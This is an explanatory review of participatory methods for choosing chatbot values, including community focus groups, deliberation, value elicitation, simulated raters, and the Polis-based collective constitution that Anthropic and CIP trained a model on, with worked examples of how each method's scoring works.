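Some requests concerned biases that are easy to miss. One participant in a Latino group noticed that the chatbot focused on the negative aspects of other cultures, and said it would be very strange if it answered a general question about the United States by bringing up gun violence. In the women's groups, participants discussed an answer that attributed the gender wage gap to time taken off to have children. They accepted that this might be broadly accurate, but said the answer left out women who don't want children or can't have them.

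Impartiality mattered to every community, making up 14% to 24% of each one's labels. The differences between communities are less reliable. Helpfulness made up 27% of labels for the Southeast Asian groups and 10% for the women's groups, but those shares represent only eight labels and two labels. With only 9 to 12 people per community, different participants might have reversed the order. A few rules were specific to one community. For example, Latino participants didn't want the chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants didn't want it to infer race from skin colour.

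The groups never raised human rights such as privacy, freedom of thought and political participation, which appeared in Claude's rules. They also never mentioned the long-term risks of powerful AI, which only Claude's rules covered.

### Is the gap between communities and developers real?

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers labelled the rules. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reprints Claude's original principles, one of which favours the response that is least racist and sexist, and least discriminatory on grounds such as language, religion and national origin. This is close to a STELA rule against prejudice or preference based on someone's racial, ethnic, cultural or religious group. Yet the researchers labelled the STELA rule "impartial" and gave that label to none of Claude's principles. They also defined "rights-respecting"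 to include freedom from discrimination, but gave that label to none of the STELA rules.

Relabelling wouldn't close the gap, however. Counting the two principles on Claude's list that are mainly about discrimination as impartial would raise the list's share from zero to only about 2%. More importantly, the list has no principle about presenting more than one side of a dispute or citing sources. These are the clearest examples of what the groups wanted that Anthropic hadn't written down.

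The developers' rules also had a narrower purpose. Bai and colleagues used principles to make their chatbot less harmful and human ratings to make it helpful. A list of principles written to reduce harm would naturally include little about helpfulness, even if the developer considered helpfulness important.

The conversations also shaped the results. All of them grew out of hate-speech themes, and the researchers had removed the most toxic material. No participant saw a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, which Llama 2's rules forbid, or express a wish for power. Some prompts asked the model for "statistics that suggest" something about a community, which is likely to produce slanted claims without sources. People who read several such answers are likely to ask for balance and citations. The study therefore shows that these participants cared about impartiality when they saw subtle bias,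 but not that they cared more about impartiality than about serious harm.

Anthropic's public exercise began with an open invitation to help pick rules for a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population, voted on rules or added their own. The resulting list includes respect for human rights and a preference for answers that are less likely to threaten humanity. Some of these principles may have come from rules already on the site rather than from participants. Even so, the list suggests that the STELA groups were silent on these subjects more because of the conversations they saw than because they were indifferent.

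The same list includes a request for answers that are "as unbiased and objective as possible" and that reflect all sides of a situation. Anthropic names objectivity and impartiality among the main differences between the public's principles and its own. Because this larger exercise used a different method and found the same gap in developers' rules as STELA, the gap is more likely to be real. But participants in the larger exercise voted individually, so group discussion wasn't necessary to discover it. A history of marginalisation wasn't necessary either, though Bergman and colleagues tentatively suggest it as a reason for their participants' emphasis on impartiality.

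### What did the discussion add?

STELA had no comparison group of people who judged the same conversations without discussing them. Participants did rate each conversation and write down their reasons before they met, which would have allowed a weaker comparison. The researchers could have drafted one set of rules from these surveys and another from the sessions, to see which rules appeared only after discussion. But they drew the rules from the sessions alone, and the article gives no figures for how the ratings changed after discussion.

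*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) suggests that discussion can change how people make judgements as well as the scores they give. Participants judged street images individually and then in small groups, and the group judgements weren't simply averages of the individual ones. In several cases, people reinterpreted the criteria, noticed different things in the image or revised their earlier ratings. Some of this could come from looking at an image a second time, and judging a street is quite different from judging a chatbot. Still, it would be risky to assume that STELA's participants would have produced the same rules alone.

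Bergman and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say the process was not fully deliberative, because participants didn't have to reach a consensus, or fully participatory, because participants neither used the chatbot nor proposed rules themselves. They also say they sought depth rather than statistically replicable results. They expect the exact views to vary with different participants, but think other researchers could test whether the concerns shared by several communities recur. For rigour, they relied on comparing the two researchers' work and on the outside review.

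This is a good defence of the 38 rules as a list of things a developer should consider, but not of the percentages, which are a quantitative comparison and depend heavily on which conversations were chosen. The outside experts couldn't correct for that choice, because their task was to check the rules against what participants had said about the conversations they were given.

Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the community rules, and they say it remains to be seen whether these rules reduce harm better than developers' rules. Some of the community rules would be hard to apply. For instance, a rater or an AI judge would have to decide when one side of a political issue has a much stronger factual basis.

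Anthropic's rules for Claude have also changed since 2023. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics a default, which a business using Claude can turn off for purposes such as debate practice. Anthropic also wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to express no more confidence than it has. STELA's comparison with Claude therefore shows what Anthropic had left out in 2023, but it no longer describes Claude's rules.

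### Letting participants choose the examples

Participants can have more control over what they discuss. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups on image generators with 36 people who had cultural knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. Between two 90-minute sessions, participants suggested prompts based on landmarks, events and figures they thought a model should recognise. The researchers still reworded the prompts and selected the images, produced by four models, that participants reviewed in the second session. Participants found that the models failed to recognise some subjects, defaulted to dominant cultures and repeated stereotypes.

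Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *CALMA* that STELA relied on researchers' samples and themes. They instead let participants both hold the conversations and decide how to judge them, in order to find the axes that matter for a particular use of AI. An axis is a dimension on which answers can differ, such as how difficult the language is. Where an answer should fall on that axis is a separate question.

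The process has four steps:

1. Participants learn about the intended use and practise labelling answers, with examples from an unrelated subject so as not to influence them.
2. They talk to the model about whatever they like within that use.
3. They label the qualities they notice in its answers, both in their own conversations and in a small set that everyone labels, then group related labels together.
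4. They meet to compare labels, agree on definitions and choose the most important axes.

Soni and colleagues tried this with 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all US citizens, and 15 professionals from India. The model acted as a history tutor for high-school students in India. The American students asked about topics like the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, while the Indian professionals asked about ancient civilisations, colonial rule and Kashmir.

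People read the same answer very differently. The MIT students' labels for a short account of Thanksgiving, which described the Pilgrims sharing a meal with the Wampanoag, ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "incomplete" and "racially biased". Both the students and the Indian professionals used the word "bias", but the professionals mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students meant race and cultural framing. A developer who only counted labels would have treated these as the same complaint.

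The students agreed on six axes and the professionals on eleven. Both lists included sources, empathy, the complexity of the language and attention to different groups' perspectives on history. The students added openness about gaps in the model's knowledge and coverage of places beyond the user's own region. One student thought an American pupil who asks about the first president should obviously hear about George Washington, but the answer to a question about who invented printing should also cover countries outside the West. The Indian professionals' list included the perspectives of both coloniser and colonised, the correction of false premises in questions, and the school of thought behind an answer, which a teacher might change to show pupils a different interpretation.

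These results support part of what STELA found. Two quite different groups, working mostly from their own conversations, again asked for sources and more than one perspective, and the students also wanted the model to admit its limits. But anyone might ask for these things about history, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. An axis also gives a developer less guidance than a rule does. The students, for example, defined geographic breadth partly by asking whether the model should give only locally relevant information or global context as well. One participant found it hard to separate the axes from politics, because people notice a dimension as a result of where they stand on it.

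The differences between the two lists are hard to interpret. The six students met in person and had more time to refine their definitions than the twelve professionals, who met online and lost time to technical problems. The professionals' longer list may therefore partly reflect unfinished discussion. Both groups had too many men, and Soni and colleagues warn against treating the axes as the preferences of any community. Until the researchers improved the training, some labels, such as "summary" and "conclusion", described an answer's structure rather than its qualities.

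### A health test built with Indian communities

Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in India, drew on community knowledge without a group discussion. Between June and August 2025, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations that work on health (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2026). They used the interviews to define eight topics, such as maternal health and care for older people, plus a category for everything else. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, based on their own lives and concerns.

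Many of the questions involve family or custom as much as medicine. One woman had a daughter by Caesarean section six years ago. Everyone now says she should have another child, and she would like a vaginal birth this time. In another question, older women at home say to breastfeed immediately after birth, but hospital doctors prevent it. Someone else has heard from a friend that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and wants to know if it's true. Medical exam questions, which are often used to test health models, seldom contain dilemmas like these.

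The workers' questions also show how easily an example can influence people. After reading instructions with sample questions for each topic, including one about snakebite, several workers wrote about rat bites. A sample about avoiding mango and jackfruit during pregnancy may have led one worker to ask about papaya leaves. If a single example can influence what people write in an open-ended task, a full session spent on researcher-selected conversations probably had a larger effect in STELA.

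The organisations' requests nevertheless resemble those of the STELA groups. They wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, because people often leave out important information. They also wanted it to use accessible language, avoid a premature diagnosis and take account of the user's family and social situation. But one preferred a reassuring answer, even if slightly optimistic, that sent the user to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. One organisation reported that its chatbot had not been widely adopted because health workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web. STELA's sessions were unlikely to produce this kind of information because they were about how a chatbot should answer.

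The scoring left out much of this advice. The test covered only single replies, so Hamna and colleagues reduced the advice to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. None of these specifically rewards a chatbot for asking a question first, or for recognising that a mother-in-law may have a say in the decision. They are fairly standard for any chatbot, so the community's influence is clearer in the questions than in the scoring. Raters could still apply their own standards when they chose between two answers, because the researchers gave them no guidelines on what made one better.

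In the last phase, 23 data workers individually rated answers from three models, and two AI judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated the same answers. The AI judges gave nearly everything high marks, while the workers' scores varied about four times as much relative to their average. The correlation between the workers' scores and those of either AI judge was only about 0.13, compared with about 0.40 between the two AI judges (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). Everyone ranked Llama 3.1 last, but the workers preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M.

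Hamna and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't replace human evaluators in this setting, though they might sort answers so that people can focus on the most important ones. The workers penalised missing information and awkward language that the AI judges tended to overlook. But the workers had no medical expertise and said that accuracy was difficult to assess, so their low correlation with the AI judges doesn't prove that the workers were right. Hamna and colleagues want experts to judge accuracy and safety in future versions.

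## How is a conversation turned into a training signal?

A transcript contains few ready-made comparisons or principles, so someone has to convert it before RLHF or Constitutional AI can use it. STELA converts its transcripts only as far as written rules. Tracing one remark to a label shows how much depends on whoever converts it.

### One remark, two rules

Suppose a developer pays people who look after elderly parents to discuss a chatbot. The group and its comments are invented, but the steps are realistic:

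1. The transcript records a remark. One carer says, "I told it Dad won't take his tablets, and it said to ring his doctor. I'd thought of that." Her tone is missing, and so is any sign of whether the others nodded.
2. A researcher writes a rule: "Suggest practical things the user can do at home, as well as any referral." The father, the tablets and the carer's irritation disappear.
3. A model writes two answers to a new request, from a user whose mother has stopped eating lunch. Answer A suggests smaller portions, favourite foods and eating together. Answer B asks when this started and what the user has already tried.
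4. An AI judge applies the rule and picks A, because only A contains practical suggestions. The training data now hold the request, both answers and the label "A preferred", with no trace of the carer or the rule.

A second researcher focuses more on the end of the remark. The carer was annoyed because the chatbot told her something she already knew, so this researcher writes the rule "Find out what the user has already tried before giving advice." Under this rule, the AI judge picks B.

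Both rules are fair readings of the same remark, but they would train the model in opposite directions. The choice also affects many labels at once. If the developer uses the first rule to label 1,000 similar pairs, the reward model is trained as if they were 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, although they all rest on one researcher's reading of one remark. If that reading is wrong, the labels will repeat the same mistake, whereas careless mistakes by many independent crowdworkers would partly cancel out.

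The obvious remedy is to ask the carer which rule she meant. She might give a condition that neither researcher wrote down, such as wanting suggestions late at night, when the surgery is closed, and questions during the day.

Participants should check both the rules and the labels. Approving a rule isn't enough, because people don't always foresee what their own rules imply. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a participant who wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Checking only the labels isn't enough either. The carer might pick A because it sounds warmer, and the developer would mistake this for support for the first rule.

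Participants don't need to check many labels if the developer shows them pairs on which the two rules are known to disagree. If the rules disagree about 30% of pairs, five pairs chosen at random have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of including no disagreement.

The carer can't check some things. For example, an elderly person who stops eating may be ill, and the carer may not know whether advice about portions would delay a diagnosis.

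### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) ask the public what a chatbot should achieve and ask experts how it should behave to achieve it. They separate the questions because, they argue, ordinary ratings mix them. A rater who wants someone in a health crisis to survive will prefer the answer she expects to help, but her expectation may be wrong. Two raters who want the same outcome can also choose different answers and so appear to disagree about values.

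They tried the method on three kinds of mental health request: general questions, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. It has five steps:

1. On Remesh, about 300 people discussed how a chatbot should handle such requests. They shared relevant experiences, then wrote more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Only about ten people voted on each statement, and software predicted the other votes. Roughly 97% of the votes were therefore estimates.
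2. The researchers calculated each statement's support in every demographic group and scored it by the lowest figure. A statement with 90% support among young people and 30% among older people would score 30%. GPT-4 condensed the statements that scored above about 50% into draft objectives. Demands that matter greatly to one group but not to another drop out here, as do the personal experiences.
3. Seven mental health experts edited the drafts, and about 300 people voted on the results in a second dialogue. The researchers kept objectives with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group. This vote can catch an objective that GPT-4 or the experts distorted, but it can't restore one they left out.
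4. The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of request, with help from GPT-4, and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who said it would help minus the share who said it would hurt, averaged across the objectives. The public did not vote on the rules.
5. Another model, GPT-4o, scored how well an answer followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). A weighted average combined these scores into one number, which no longer shows which rules the answer broke.

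The last step uses this formula:

score = sum of (weight × rule score) / sum of weights

Suppose an answer follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2. Its score is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

One objective for high-risk requests was for the user to avoid impulsive actions. Experts thought a rule against unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to break up with their partner, would help achieve this. A member of the public might share the objective without thinking of the rule.

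Support for the final sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%, and at least 92% in every demographic group. An earlier process had produced a whole policy on mental health, including how the model should behave, and only 76% of the public supported it. Konya and colleagues suspect the difference comes from separating aims from predictions. That is plausible, but it's also hard to vote against an objective like helping users avoid harmful stereotypes about mental health. People may still disagree about the rules, which the public didn't vote on.

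To test the scores, mental health experts judged how well 65 answers served the objectives. The correlation between their judgements and the automatic scores was 0.84. When an answer the experts considered aligned with the objectives was compared with one they considered misaligned, the aligned answer had the higher automatic score about 96% of the time. This is a good result for a small sample. It shows that written rules can reproduce expert judgement in this area, but not that the public would judge the answers the same way.

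The weights made almost no difference, since the correlation without them was 0.83. The experts' initial support for a rule was slightly negatively correlated with how well the rule predicted their verdicts on answers. Their view of a rule's importance was a somewhat better guide after they had considered its effect on each objective. With so few answers, this is only weak evidence for asking reviewers what a rule will do before asking if they like it.

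Konya and colleagues propose using the scores to create training data, block low-scoring answers or test a model before release. They did not train a model on the scores.

### The values behind opinions

Moral Graph Elicitation interviews are also meant to find agreement beneath disputes about how a chatbot should behave, but in people's reasons. The interviews produce a moral graph. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried the method with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes.

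1. Each participant chose one of three requests: the Christian girl's question about abortion, a parent's question about a ten-year-old who won't do homework, or a question about the weapons that rioters used on 6 January. GPT-4 asked what a chatbot should pay attention to when answering. If the participant offered a slogan, it could ask about a choice they had made or someone they admired. The participant's position on the issue itself was deliberately left behind.
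2. GPT-4 wrote a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. This step can change more than the wording. Behind an instruction to consult a religious leader, for example, the interviewer may find a wish for the girl to have wise mentors. Someone for whom the religious authority was the point might not accept a mentor as a substitute.
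3. The researchers merged cards that expressed the same value, which left 85 values. Small differences between people's cards disappeared.
4. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moved from one value to another. In one, a parent who used to focus on inspiring discipline realises that igniting curiosity covers everything that matters. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. Minority verdicts did not appear in the graph.
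5. To rank the values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, some of A's support passes to D. The ranking therefore assumes that such judgements carry over from one comparison to the next.

The final graph had 100 arrows. To use it, a developer would identify the situation in a conversation, such as a user in distress, find the highest-ranked value for that situation, and score answers against the list on that value's card. A card gives an AI judge more specific criteria than "be helpful" does. For example, a criterion on one card is whether the chatbot can encourage the person to make their own choice "without imposing any other agenda".

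Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the graph placed their own value fairly, even if others had judged another value wiser. Participants whose first replies were highly ideological felt as well represented as anyone else. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises with equivalent samples, and the moral graph received higher ratings than Polis on every relevant question.

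The ranking may bring out relevant experience, but the evidence comes from only one value in one scenario. Among 60 people who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

A bigger concern is that GPT-4 conducted the interviews, wrote the cards and wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A good writer could probably make a parent's move from curiosity to discipline look like one too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway participants. One way to find out would be to show half of them stories in which the change runs the other way, and see whether the arrow reverses.

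The approval ratings also don't cover a trained model, because there wasn't one. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, notes that participants judged only the process. The organisers expect satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

### A reward model for one person

Both of these methods produce a single target for everyone. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) instead builds a separate reward model for each person from that person's conversation with an AI, using a method called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. In the first study, participants watched a simple simulated agent collect apples in a grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner, and explained whether the agent behaved respectfully.

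1. The system groups recorded behaviours by similarity and shows the participant a typical example from each group. The participant explains in one to three sentences whether the agent is respectful. Unusual behaviours may never appear.
2. A language model guesses what the participant is basing these judgements on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other considerations, such as whether the agent picks up rubbish. The participant accepts or rejects them, and can revise the earlier explanations. By this point it may be hard to separate what the participant thought originally from what the system suggested.
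3. The system finds the behaviour it is least sure about and asks the participant to explain that one too.
4. The whole conversation goes into a language model's prompt, and the model labels new behaviours as respectful or disrespectful. This preserves the participant's words, but the label doesn't show how strongly the participant would feel about a case.

In the third step, uncertainty depends on the probabilities that the model gives to the two labels:

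uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02, so the system asks about the first case. The same approach would help the developer in the carers example, because uncertain cases are often those where two readings of a remark conflict.

The first study had 21 participants. The second had nine, who decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. All of them came from the University of Waterloo in Canada. After the dialogue, they labelled 50 scenarios. Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test how accurately several reward models predicted each person's labels, a task on which guessing would score about 50%.

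| Reward model | Respect study | Driving study |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective exchange | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The reflective exchange helped in both studies. But the version without it also had less conversation to draw on, so part of the improvement may come from people saying more rather than from reflecting.

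Dialogue did better than labels in the first study, which was about respect, and clearly worse in the second, which was about driving. One reason is that people disagreed more about respect. Participants used 12 different criteria between them, and only two people used the same set. One cared only about whether the agent stayed in its orchard, while others excused trespassing if the neighbour had done it first. A model trained on their pooled labels did no better than chance. In the driving study, most people wanted to minimise casualties and take account of traffic rules.

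In the driving study, the networks in the table also had the advantage of receiving each dilemma as a ready-made list of 26 numbers describing who was at risk and other relevant facts. Networks that learned from pictures scored 67% with one person's labels, close to the dialogue's 65%.

At participants' average pace, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second, whereas the dialogue took an average of 16 and 18 minutes. But participants labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, when they had already worked out what they thought, so labelling without it might have been slower or less consistent.

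The comparison between dialogue and labels still isn't fair, because the dialogue went to a language model that had already learned a great deal about respect and traffic, while the labels went to small networks trained from scratch. Giving the same language model 30 labelled examples would have been a better test. In an earlier version of the work, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), Blair and colleagues also state that they tested only the reward models and did not train an agent with them.

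### Simulated raters

Organisers can't call participants back to compare every new pair of answers, so some projects use simulated raters. A simulated rater is a language model that tries to answer as a particular person would, using a record of what that person has said. Others go further and have AI representatives debate on people's behalf.

The best-known attempt began with interviews of 1,052 US adults in 2024. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, have since revised the study using a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. Their method could supply preference data in three steps:

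1. An AI interviewer talks with each participant for about two hours, covering their life story and views on society, and asks follow-up questions. The transcripts average about 6,500 words and contain only what the interview happened to reach.
2. The transcript goes into a language model's prompt, with an instruction to imitate the participant. Much of the detail turns out to be dispensable for predicting survey answers. Removing a random 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points.
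3. The model answers new questions in the participant's place. To produce training data, a developer would show it two chatbot answers and record its choice. The real person has no opportunity to object or have second thoughts.

Park and colleagues mainly tested how well the simulations predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, to show how consistent their own answers were. The study did not test choices between chatbot answers.

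| Information about the person | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of answers, so demographics added almost nothing. Interviews helped considerably, but survey questions helped just as much. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. A conversation about someone's childhood and work may be less useful for predicting whether they want a chatbot to ask questions before it gives advice.

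*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites a figure from an earlier version of the study, in which the simulations reached 85% of participants' own consistency. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, this measure divides the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency, so it does not mean that the simulations were right 85% of the time. If someone repeats 80% of their answers two weeks later and the simulation matches 68%, it scores 0.68 / 0.80 = 85%.

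Interviews did not improve predictions in economic games, where participants divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. What people say about themselves may not reveal how they behave when something is at stake. The simulated group's answers also varied less than the real group's, with only 87% of the spread even when interviews and surveys were combined, and its attitudes were more closely tied to political ideology. A developer who used simulated raters to look for disagreement would therefore tend to miss people whose views don't fit their political camp.

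Several of the researchers have founded or hold shares in companies that sell simulations of people, although they collected the data before those companies existed.

Later tests of detailed personal information have been less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared simulations built from extensive survey data with ones built only from demographics. Their accuracy was practically identical, at 0.748 and 0.746, while random answers scored 0.629. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), simulations built from more than 500 survey responses per person averaged 71.7% accuracy but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

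In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether follow-up questions matter. They randomly assigned American homeowners to an adaptive interview about windows and doors with an AI or to a fixed set of spoken questions on the same topic. A separate, smaller group spoke to professional interviewers. Each condition cost about $5,000 at market prices, and the AI interviews uncovered the most customer needs for the money.

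The researchers then built simulations from the two larger groups' interviews to predict each person's reactions to advertisements and marketing claims. Simulations based on either kind of interview predicted these reactions better than demographics did. The follow-up questions in the adaptive interviews helped reveal what people wanted, but they gave no detectable advantage over fixed questions in predicting people's choices. If that also holds for chatbots, a developer would gain more from using dialogue to write rules than to build simulated raters.

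### The missing comparison

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know whether dialogue produces a better model than ratings do. The closest test here is a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, who gave each participant five minutes to convey their preferences in one of several ways. In the article recommendation task, some participants answered open-ended questions from GPT-4, while others labelled online articles as interesting or not. GPT-4 then predicted which new articles each person would want to read, and its predictions were significantly better after the questions than after the labelling.

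This comparison used the same model and the same amount of participants' time for both methods, unlike the comparison with small neural networks. But GPT-4 read the answers or labels in its prompt, so the experiment didn't train a model on them. Taste in articles is also simpler than the question of how a chatbot should treat a distressed user. And the participants never heard each other's views.

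None of these studies compared training a model on dialogue with training the same model on ratings that cost the same to collect. This is a serious gap because the case for dialogue as training data rests on that comparison. The existing results show that people can explain their preferences, that a model can apply what they said, and that participants often like being asked. Even so, a developer might get a better model by spending the same money on ratings.

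Researchers could compare discussion with rating in a fairly simple experiment. They would recruit from one community, randomly assign people to discussion or rating, and give both groups the same total budget, including the cost of moderators and of converting the transcripts. They would then train one copy of a model on each group's data. Other members of the community would compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, and experts would check the answers for accuracy.

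A third arm could combine the methods. Deng and colleagues found that their simulations predicted ratings better when given the person's response to just one similar task. A few labels at the end of a discussion might help in a similar way, and would also let participants check their rules.

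## What happened when a model was trained on a constitution written by the public?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a San Francisco organisation that works on public input into AI, trained a model on the most widely accepted of the rules that about 1,000 Americans had voted on. They compared it with a model they trained on Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues published the full account in 2024. The dialogue projects described earlier did not train a chatbot on the rules or scores they produced.

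The experiment can show whether a developer can train a model on rules from the public and what changes as a result, but not whether dialogue works better than ratings, because participants voted far more than they talked and both models learned from written principles.

### Collecting the rules

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, people submitted confused or irrelevant text, including a rambling sentence about whether someone was going on vacation.

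Participants voted on statements through a website built around Polis. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Seven drew on Anthropic's constitution, and the researchers marked eight as potentially controversial, including one that put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

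Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275, or 24%. That is fairly strict compared with the Polis exercises that *It Takes Three to Converse* examined, where organisers approved about 38% of participants' statements.

CIP removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with requests that training on principles couldn't meet. For instance, it rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything, and it rejected a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. The process therefore excluded views on what a chatbot can do and who can use it, though people may care about these as much as about how it words its answers.

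The published participant numbers don't match. The paper gives 1,002 participants, but its two opinion groups have 708 and 386 members, or 1,094 in total. Huang and colleagues explain in their announcement of the results that the picture of the groups shows the raw data, before they removed invalid participants and statements. The vote total may also come from the raw data, since 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would be about 38 each, but they report an average of 34.

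### How Polis measures agreement across groups

The researchers next had to decide which of the 275 statements the public had accepted. They used a score called group-aware consensus, which is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with a statement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software finds the groups and calculates the score:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. In Anthropic's exercise, at most about 14% of the table consisted of real votes, because most people voted on only a few dozen of the 275 statements.
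2. It finds the two dimensions along which participants' votes differ most, and uses them to place everyone on a map. Participants who vote alike end up close together.
3. It divides the map into two, three, four or five groups, and keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups. In this case it found two.
4. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with each statement, and multiplies the shares together.

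For two groups, A and B, the formula is:

score = P(agree in A) × P(agree in B)

Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees by adding 1 to the number of people who agreed and 2 to the number who voted, then dividing the first total by the second. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, explains in its guide *Group Informed Consensus* that this gives a group with no votes a neutral 50%. If eight of ten voters agree, the estimate is 9/12, or 75%. The adjustment hardly matters once a group has cast many votes. Passes count as votes, so passing lowers the score as much as disagreeing.

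The score is meant to stop a large group from overruling a small one. Huang and colleagues included statements that scored at least 0.723. The table applies this cut-off to four invented statements, using the real sizes of the two groups.

| Agreement in group A (708 people) | Agreement in group B (386 people) | Agreement overall | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.731 | Yes |
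| 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.720 | No |
| 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.700 | No |
| 95% | 50% | 79% | 0.475 | No |

The first statement has less overall support than the next two, but it is the only one that passes, because both groups like it about equally. About 79% of participants support the last statement, but it fails by a wide margin because group B is evenly split. The two groups count equally in the score, although A is almost twice as large.

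The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A statement that 90% of each group accepts scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three, 0.66 with four and 0.59 with five. If every statement's score fell equally, the researchers could largely correct for this by lowering the cut-off, but a different grouping can also change how the statements rank.

Suppose 95% of group A and 80% of group B agree with one statement, while 87% of both groups agree with another. The first scores 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.760 and the second scores 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.757. Now suppose group B is split into two equal groups, one with 100% support for the first statement and the other with 60%. The first statement's score drops to 0.95 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.57. If the second statement has 87% support in all three groups, it scores 0.66 and moves ahead, even though nobody has changed a vote.

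The number of groups therefore matters, but it isn't very stable. *It Takes Three to Converse* recalculated the groups in 112 Polis exercises from the final votes and got a different number in 42 of them, usually a higher one. Polis starts each calculation from the previous result, so its groups depend partly on the order the votes arrived in. Neither number is necessarily right, and the Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary significantly with how the software draws the groups.

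Chance also affected which statements ended up just above or just below 0.723. The 275 statements that CIP kept received at most about 139 votes each on average. If votes were proportional to group size, about 90 of those came from A and 49 from B. With so few votes, a statement whose true level of agreement is 90% in A and 80% in B would score below 0.66 or above 0.78 about a third of the time.

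Other ways of choosing statements might satisfy people more. *It Takes Three to Converse* cites a randomised trial in which Venkat (2024) showed summaries produced by different methods to a nationally representative sample. Participants felt better represented by the summary from a method based on social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences, than by the Polis summary.

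### From votes to 75 principles

The 0.723 cut-off resulted from matching the length of Anthropic's constitution, not from a view about how much agreement a rule should need. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in that document's 58 principles. They then took public statements from the highest score down, counting the distinct ideas in each, until they had 95. The last statement they included scored 0.723. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in size because they didn't know how the training method would handle a much longer one.

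The average score was 0.64 and the median 0.70, so slightly fewer than half of the statements passed. Those with too little support included "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister".

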